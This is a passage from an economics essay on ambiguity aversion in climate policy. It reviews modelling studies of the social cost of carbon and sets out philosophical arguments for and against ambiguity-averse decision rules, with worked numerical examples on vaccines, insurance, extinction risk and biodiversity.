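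The simulations compared two fixed paths and did not look for the best one. The 560 ppm path was already better than business as usual without any ambiguity aversion, so aversion changed only the size of its advantage. The study therefore shows that aversion can make a given cut more valuable, but provides less evidence about how deep the cut should be. The simulations also don't let people respond to bad news. Emissions under business as usual continue as planned even if climate sensitivity turns out to be very high, which makes the worst cases worse. The study left out ambiguity about damages and costs. It also left out tipping points, at which part of the climate system shifts abruptly, because Millner and colleagues considered the science too young to use.

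### When governments can respond

In *Pricing an Unknown Climate*, Jensen and Traeger (2022) removed the restriction to fixed paths. In their version of DICE, a planner chooses the best emissions each year, observes the temperature and updates her beliefs about climate sensitivity. They measured the social cost of carbon, which is the present value of the harm from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. When policy is optimal, this cost equals the best carbon tax. Raising the coefficient of ambiguity aversion from 0 to 80 increased the cost in 2015 by less than $4.

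A planner who expects her successors to cut emissions if the news is bad has less to fear from a high climate sensitivity. Jensen and Traeger suggest that this explains why studies of fixed policies find larger effects from ambiguity aversion. When they started the model with far more carbon in the air than the best policy would allow, and with very uncertain beliefs, ambiguity aversion raised the social cost of carbon by up to almost 150%. They doubt that a government should tax carbon more heavily today merely because it expects later, better-informed governments to do nothing. That is fair for an ideal planner, but a real government may have good reason to expect a weak response.

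The two studies differ less than they seem to. Jensen and Traeger's main case uses DICE's damages, with which Millner and colleagues also found that ambiguity aversion had very little effect. Jensen and Traeger also tried damages that rise with the cube of temperature, but this is still far below Weitzman's power of 6.75. They model beliefs about climate sensitivity with a normal distribution, which gives extreme values little weight, and they acknowledge that "fat tails" might increase the effect.

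The decision rule may also contribute to the small effect. It applies ambiguity aversion one year at a time, and a single year's temperature provides little information about climate sensitivity. The planner's position next year therefore differs little across the possible sensitivities, so there is little disagreement for the concave function to penalise. Jensen and Traeger say that the small effect needs further investigation.

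In *Ambiguous tipping points*, Lemoine and Traeger (2016) found that ambiguity aversion raised the optimal carbon tax "only by a small amount", even in a model with a tipping point at an unknown temperature, which makes the future worse more suddenly. Ambiguity aversion can affect the tax in this model through the chance of crossing the threshold and through the different effects of policy before and after the crossing.

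Titton (2026) gives a much larger estimate in *The Uncertainty Premium of Climate Tipping Points*, finding that Knightian uncertainty about tipping points adds between 12% and 50% to the social cost of carbon, and that discovering a tipping point early would reduce this premium by only 9%. Titton compares an uncertain planner with one who has complete information, whereas Lemoine and Traeger compare an ambiguity-averse planner with a neutral one who is just as uncertain. Titton's figure therefore includes the effect of uncertainty itself, which a neutral planner would also face.

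### Fear of missing a technology

Studies that use robust methods, in the tradition of Hansen and Sargent's multiplier preferences, have found bigger effects even with optimal policy. Jensen and Traeger report that Barnett, Brock and Hansen found an economically significant increase in the social cost of carbon in 2020, in a model with uncertain climate sensitivity and damages but no learning. Jensen and Traeger attribute such results to extreme ambiguity aversion, because robust methods can be read as the limit in which only the worst model counts. That explanation doesn't fully apply when the penalty on distant distributions is finite, as it is in the latest work from this group.

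In *Uncertainty, Social Valuation, and Climate Change Policy*, Barnett, Brock and colleagues (2026) studied a planner who chooses emissions and spending on research into an entirely clean technology. The technology arrives at a random time, sooner on average if research spending has been higher, and ends emissions. The planner doubts four parts of the model: the warming caused by emissions, the damage from warming, the productivity of capital and the arrival of the technology. They used 144 climate models for the warming. They ran the model with each doubt alone and then with all four, at two levels of aversion. The table gives the cost of warming in the model's own units and emissions in billions of tonnes of carbon.

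| What the planner doubts | Cost of warming, less averse | Cost of warming, more averse | Emissions, less averse | Emissions, more averse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.7 | 54.7 | 9.32 | 9.32 |
| Climate models | 54.6 | 54.6 | 9.31 | 9.31 |
| Damages | 57.1 | 59.5 | 9.29 | 9.27 |
| Productivity | 54.2 | 53.5 | 9.32 | 9.33 |
| Clean technology | 84.2 | 133.4 | 9.09 | 8.79 |
| All four | 94.6 | 187.3 | 9.01 | 8.48 |

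Ambiguity about the climate, the only kind in the 2013 study, adds nothing here. Even the more averse planner shifts the average warming response of the 144 models only from 1.86 to 1.95. Nearly all of the effect comes from fear that the clean technology will arrive late, in which case today's emissions will do harm for longer. A planner without ambiguity aversion gives the technology a 60% chance of arriving before the full extent of climate damages is known. The less averse planner acts as if this chance were 47%, and the more averse one as if it were 22%.

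Ambiguity about technology can push policy in either direction, depending on what is ambiguous. In the earlier example, the government did not know how much a cut would cost, and this ambiguity reduced abatement. Here the planner doesn't know when cuts will become unnecessary. The pessimistic case is a long wait with dirty technology, which makes cutting emissions now more valuable.

The planner responds mainly through research. When all four doubts are active, the more averse planner cuts emissions by 9% but increases research spending from 0.6% to 3.3% of output. At still higher aversion, she spends less on research because she becomes too pessimistic about whether it will succeed. Barnett and colleagues call their model highly stylised and offer its numbers as illustrations. They leave the choice of aversion level to society, and report the implied probabilities so that readers can judge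 whether each level is reasonable; acting as if a 60% chance were 22% seems very cautious.

### How harmful would high warming be?

The 2013 result depends on damages at 4 or 5°C, which nobody has observed. Heal and Millner wrote in 2017 that the usual quadratic damage function had no empirical or theoretical justification. Economists have since produced much more evidence. Hsiang (2025) reviews it in *The Global Economic Impact of Climate Change* and concludes that unmitigated climate change would probably have substantial, unequal and "potentially destabilizing" consequences and cause a net economic loss.

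In the January 2026 revision of *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (2024), Bilal and Känzig estimate that 1°C of warming reduces world output by more than 20% in the long run. Earlier researchers had mostly compared countries' output with their own temperatures, but Bilal and Känzig used natural variation in global temperature, which is more closely related to extreme weather. DICE's damage function in the 2013 study gave a loss of 6.5% at 5°C, and even Weitzman's gave only 25%.

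The number is far from settled. Bilal and Känzig estimated a 12% loss from 1°C of warming in the November 2024 version of their paper. Owen and Schneider, in *The Global Versus Local Identification of Macroeconomic Damages*, say the work challenges the conventional way of estimating physical climate risk, and economists are still debating the two methods. Natural variation in global temperature is also small, so any figure for 4 or 5°C is an extrapolation.

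If damages are close to this large, ambiguity about climate sensitivity probably matters more than it did with DICE's damages, because each extra degree of warming then greatly reduces consumption. Disagreement about damages adds to the ambiguity, and by the reasoning behind Proposition 2 it should usually favour abatement. The small effect of damage ambiguity in the 2026 table does not settle this, because Barnett and colleagues chose curves roughly in line with a range that includes Nordhaus's and Weitzman's.

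Larger damages also make ambiguity aversion less important to the decision. Bilal and Känzig put the social cost of carbon above $1,200 per ton, high enough for a large country such as the United States to gain from decarbonising unilaterally. A government that accepted that figure would have reason to make deep cuts even if it were neutral towards ambiguity.

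## Is ambiguity aversion a sound guide for climate and other poorly understood risks?

When ambiguity aversion changes a policy, as it did with Weitzman's damage function, a government needs a reason to think the aversion is rational. Many people's preference for known odds is not enough, because people often make mistakes about probability. Economists such as Christopher Sims have counted Ellsberg's results among those mistakes.

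### Why a single probability may be unreasonable

Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, ask how likely it is that a Democrat will be president of the United States six years from now. Savage's theory requires an exact answer, such as 62.4%. They think that anyone who gives such a number without evidence is pretending to know something she doesn't, and that admitting ignorance is more rational.

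Savage's axioms require only that a person's choices be consistent with each other, which Gilboa and colleagues call internal coherence. They also want beliefs to fit the evidence, which they call external coherence. A smoker who starts out assigning zero probability to smoking being harmful can keep that belief whatever the evidence, because updating a probability of zero always gives zero. Few people would call him rational, even though his choices may satisfy every axiom.

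When the two kinds of coherence conflict, there may be no perfectly rational choice. Gilboa and colleagues imagine a health official deciding whether to give newborns an extra vaccine. It prevents deaths from a virus but may cause some itself, and nobody knows either probability. Inventing a number and acting on it would be hard to defend to bereaved parents. The official could keep to the default until she has good reason to leave it, but that favours the status quo. She could instead choose by the worst case, but that violates the sure-thing principle. In climate policy it is also unclear what the default is, because a government that leaves its policy alone is still changing the atmosphere.

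Gilboa and colleagues also question how widely the axioms apply. In Savage's theory, a state must specify the outcome of every available act, although a government sees only the outcome of the act it takes. If two climate policies could each lead to any of three outcomes, there are nine states, one for each pair of outcomes, and 3⁹ = 19,683 ways to assign outcomes to states. The theory treats each assignment as an act and assumes that the government can rank them all, though only two are real policies. This is a good reason to doubt that the axioms bind a government as firmly as they bind someone betting on an urn. It doesn't support maxmin expected utility, however, because that also assumes a complete ranking of the same imaginary acts.

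Heal and Millner add, following Amartya Sen and John Rawls, that nobody can judge an axiom without knowing what it implies. They object to the sure-thing principle because it leads people to treat guesses like measured frequencies. They compare it to Euclid's parallel postulate, which scholars thought self-evident for almost 2,000 years. Mathematicians eventually dropped the postulate and found consistent new geometries that Einstein later needed for general relativity. The analogy shows that rejecting a plausible axiom can be fruitful. But no measurement can show that a decision rule is rational, so we can't test one the way physicists could test the new geometries.

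### Raiffa's coin

In 1961, Howard Raiffa proposed a way to bet on Ellsberg's unknown urn. The player tosses a fair coin and bets on red if it lands heads and on black if it lands tails. If the urn holds 30 red balls and 70 black, her chance of winning is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.5, as it is for any other mixture. The coin turns unknown odds into known ones, so Raiffa concluded that she has no reason to prefer the urn with 50 balls of each colour.

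Heal and Millner grant that this argument is strong for urns, but reply that it depends on the symmetry between red and black, which also makes it natural to treat every mixture as equally likely. Real problems seldom have this symmetry, and they ask what the natural probability would be for a war in the South China Sea in 2050. The earlier two-policy example supports them. Tossing a coin between modest and deep cuts gives expected utilities of 85 and 65 under the two models, so expected utility still depends on the model, and the gap is larger than for deep cuts alone (78 and 70).

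### Plans that people later abandon

A more serious objection applies when people learn something between decisions, as they will with the climate. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, use an urn of 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the other 80 are red or yellow in an unknown proportion. A player wins 10 units of utility if a ball drawn from the urn is yellow. If it isn't, she is told so, chooses black or red, and wins 10 if she is right. She follows maxmin expected utility and thinks any mixture of red and yellow is possible.

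| Her bet if the ball is not yellow | Lowest expected utility before the draw | Lowest expected utility after hearing "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Red | 6.7 | 0 |

Before the draw, she plans to bet on red because she would then win on red or yellow, and she knows that 80 of the 120 balls are one or the other. Once she hears that the ball isn't yellow, that total no longer helps her. There may be no red balls, while the chance of black is at least one third, so she switches to black.

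The switch can cost her money. Suppose she must choose between paying 1 unit to play this game and taking a free bet that wins on black or yellow. Her plan is worth 5.7 units to her after the fee and the free bet is worth 3.3, so she pays. She then switches to black and ends up with 1 unit less than the free bet would have given her, whatever ball comes up. If she foresees the switch, she avoids this loss, but she will pay up to 3.3 units not to hear whether the ball is yellow.

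She could also stick to her plan regardless. Al-Najjar and Weinstein show that money she has already spent then affects her choice. Suppose the prize for yellow is an optional extra. If it costs 3 units, she buys it, and bets on red when the ball isn't yellow. If it costs 4, she declines and bets on black. Her bet changes with the price, even though in both cases she knows that the ball is black or red and a right answer is worth 10 more than a wrong one.

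In *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi accepts that ambiguity aversion can lead to such behaviour but denies that it is irrational. Economists would like a theory that allows every kind of ambiguity aversion, and in which people consider only what can still happen and always carry out their plans. No theory can do all three, so each defence of ambiguity aversion has to give up at least one.

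Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider restricted the kinds of ambiguity with a condition called rectangularity. The set of distributions must contain every combination of the chance of some piece of news from one distribution and the probabilities after that news from another. A person who updates each distribution in such a set separately never reverses a plan. The urn example violates this condition. One distribution gives "not yellow" a chance of one third, and another gives black a chance of one third after that news, so the set would need a distribution in which the chance of black is one ninth. The player knows that the chance of black is one third, and could meet the condition only by ignoring this. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that a theory of rational choice should not leave out decision trees merely because they cause trouble.

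According to Heal and Millner, Sujoy Mukerji pointed out that the smooth ambiguity model extends to many periods without this restriction. The player works backwards from her last decision, so she plans only what she will later want to do. The value of a bet then depends on when she gets information. Suppose there are two equally weighted models, one in which all 80 unknown balls are yellow and one in which all are red, and Φ is the square root. If she will get no information, she prefers a bet on red or yellow, worth 6.7, to one on black or yellow, worth 6.2. If she will learn whether the ball is yellow, she plans from the start to bet on black, and the game is worth 6.3 to her. She never reverses a plan, but she would pay a little to avoid learning this.

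Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff let a player's updated beliefs depend on what she had planned to do. A player who has bought the prize for yellow and planned to bet on red discards the distributions in which red had an initial chance below one sixth, because keeping them would make her switch. A player who planned to bet on black keeps them, although both have heard the same news. Siniscalchi finds nothing inconsistent in this, but shares some of Al-Najjar and Weinstein's misgivings about it.

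Siniscalchi prefers to let plans change. His player foresees her later choices and picks the best plan that she will carry out. When she refuses information, she is weighing its value against the value of controlling her later bet. If she could bind herself to any plan in advance, information could never harm her, because she could always commit to ignoring it. He illustrates this by changing the game so that information is useful. Without news she can bet only on "black or yellow" or on red alone, and with news she can choose a different bet for each message. The news raises the game's value from 3.3 to 6.7 if she can commit herself, but otherwise the value stays at 3.3, because the loss of control exactly cancels the benefit.

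Al-Najjar and Weinstein distinguish this player from a smoker who throws away her cigarettes. The smoker can't reason away her craving, whereas the player is protecting herself only from her own way of thinking about uncertainty, which she could change. Siniscalchi replies that if the player has reconsidered her preferences and kept them, critics who call them irrational are only expressing their own taste. The smoker analogy fits climate policy better than it fits the urn, since a later government makes the later decisions and today's government can't reason away its successors' views. Still, a rule that can lead to turning down free evidence is awkward for a problem where so much depends on learning.

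Economists usually require people to carry out their plans for every event in the theorist's list of states. Hill (2018), in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, rejects this assumption, which underlies the whole dispute. Hill argues that only the contingencies people actually envisage should count, and that ambiguity aversion is then compatible with both keeping plans and ignoring what can no longer happen.

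### The Bayesian position

Al-Najjar and Weinstein attribute the reversals to a confusion about belief. They say beliefs should change only when evidence arrives. Under Savage's theory, a person makes the same choice whether she fixes her whole plan in advance or waits for the news, updates and then chooses. Her probabilities stay separate from her wishes, so she can sensibly ask experts about the probabilities without asking them what she ought to want. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think the sets of distributions in the ambiguity literature do not behave like beliefs.

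Al-Najjar and Weinstein also question what an ambiguity-averse person is worried about. For the statistician Bruno de Finetti, probabilities only describe someone's own uncertainty, so there is no true probability to be ignorant of. The mathematician Émile Borel was less strict and took the true probability to be the one shared by the best-informed people. Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that even on Borel's view, not knowing the true probability calls for special caution only when someone better informed may act against you. This often happens with racing bets and used cars, and they suggest that people carry a sensible habit of suspicion into experiments where nobody has rigged the urn.

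A Bayesian policymaker therefore states her best probabilities and acts on them, even when the evidence is thin. Heal and Millner call this a defensible view. She can still be cautious, since her utility function can give great weight to catastrophe, and an average of the twenty climate-sensitivity curves still includes the high values. The argument about suspicion explains the urn experiments well. It is a weaker answer to Gilboa and colleagues, who objected that the policymaker has no grounds for her probabilities, which is true whether or not she has an opponent.

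Both sides roughly agree that a choice is rational if the person who made it doesn't regret it after learning its implications. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found in 1974 that people often kept violating the sure-thing principle after hearing how their choices broke it. Al-Najjar and Weinstein cite experiments on a different error, judging an event less likely than one of its own parts, which became much rarer when subjects could earn a little money or consult one another. On this evidence, Ellsberg's choices look less like a mistake. But Slovic and Tversky tested single bets, and Al-Najjar and Weinstein think people should be embarrassed by what ambiguity aversion leads to in the decision trees.

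Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2009), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, separate two standards that this debate tends to mix. A choice is objectively rational if the person can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others cannot convince her that it is wrong. Ambiguity aversion in climate policy seems to be only subjectively rational, but so does any particular set of weights on the twenty curves. Heal and Millner do not expect a decisive argument and say that reasonable people can disagree. They conclude that policy analysis should take account of preferences with and without ambiguity aversion, much as it has to take account of disagreements about the discount rate.

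### Which action does aversion favour?

To apply these rules to another risk, an analyst needs a list of possible outcomes and, for the rules that use probabilities, a set of credible models. Even then, the reasoning behind Proposition 2 implies that ambiguity aversion favours actions that narrow the spread between the models, which may not be the actions that look cautious.

The vaccine decision illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose two equally weighted models disagree about either the virus or the vaccine. The table gives expected deaths per million babies.

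| What the models disagree about | Deaths without the vaccine | Deaths with the vaccine | Choice by average deaths | Choice by the worse model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How deadly the virus is | 20 or 120 | 75 | No vaccine | Vaccine |
| How harmful the vaccine is | 75 | 20 or 120 | Vaccine | No vaccine |

An official who judges by the worse model vaccinates in the first case but not in the second. Gilboa and colleagues also discuss whether to attack a country suspected of building nuclear weapons when experts disagree about its technology and intentions. An attack might reduce disagreement about the weapons but increase disagreement about what would happen next, so ambiguity aversion alone favours neither peace nor war.

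Ambiguity aversion affects sellers and buyers of catastrophe insurance in opposite ways. Suppose a company insures 1,000 houses for $100,000 each, and one model gives each house a 1% chance of destruction this year while another gives 3%. Expected claims are $1 million under the first model and $3 million under the second. Selling more policies helps to average out chance losses, but it widens the gap between the two expected totals. An ambiguity-averse insurer will therefore want a higher premium or fewer customers, while an ambiguity-averse householder will want more cover, because with full cover her finances don't depend on which model is right.

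With threats to human survival, the answer can also depend on what the decision maker is averse to ambiguity about. Suppose survival this century is worth 100 and extinction 0, and the risk of extinction is 2% under one model and 20% under another. A safety programme would leave the risk unchanged under the first model but cut it to 12% under the second. The same money could instead buy an unrelated benefit worth 4.5 under either model.

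| Use of the money | Expected utility, low-risk model | Expected utility, high-risk model | Average | Smallest improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety programme | 98 | 88 | 93 | 0 |
| Unrelated benefit | 102.5 | 84.5 | 93.5 | 4.5 |

A neutral donor narrowly prefers the unrelated benefit. A donor who applies maxmin expected utility to how the world turns out chooses the safety programme, by 88 to 84.5. But if she applies the same rule to the difference her own money makes, she chooses the unrelated benefit, because the programme may achieve nothing. The rules in Heal and Millner's papers apply to how the world turns out, which seems right for a government responsible for the whole outcome.

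### Biodiversity and unforeseen outcomes

Heal and Millner chose the loss of biodiversity as their second main example. Some of biodiversity's value comes from species that turn out to be useful. Bayer has sold at least €4 billion of a diabetes drug whose key ingredient it makes with bacteria from a Kenyan lake. The standard technique for copying DNA depends on an enzyme from a bacterium discovered in a hot spring in Yellowstone. Economists have built several models of what species are worth as a source of drugs, but the estimates differ widely, and there is seldom objective evidence about how likely each is to be right.

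Even less is known about the other benefits. A seed bank had kept a rice variety that was extinct in the wild, and that variety saved Asian crops from a virus. Economists have a theoretical framework for valuing such genetic variety but little data to use in it. In a roughly twenty-year experiment, grassland plots with more species performed 270% better than plots with fewer, but no model translates that result into a value for whole ecosystems.

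This is a problem for Heal and Millner's proposal. Their general model of environmental policy assumes several probability distributions for the cost of biodiversity loss, but they say nobody has these for most of the benefits. An analyst who used only the drug models would in effect value all the other benefits at zero, and no degree of ambiguity aversion would correct that. Plain maxmin requires a worst outcome rather than probabilities, but ecologists cannot say with any confidence what that outcome would be.

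Climate models leave out some possible outcomes. Heal and Millner admit that economists lack a good picture of all the possible states of the world, and advise them to "expect the unexpected", but their decision rules cannot account for an outcome that nobody has listed. Al-Najjar and Weinstein report that Gilboa and Schmeidler (1994) and Mukerji (1997) showed that certain ambiguity models simplify a larger problem with ordinary probabilities by leaving out some relevant states. A person might then be ambiguity averse partly because she suspects that her list of states is incomplete. That would give her a reason to distrust her probabilities, but not a reason to prefer one policy over another, since the surprise could come from the warming or from a technology meant to prevent it.
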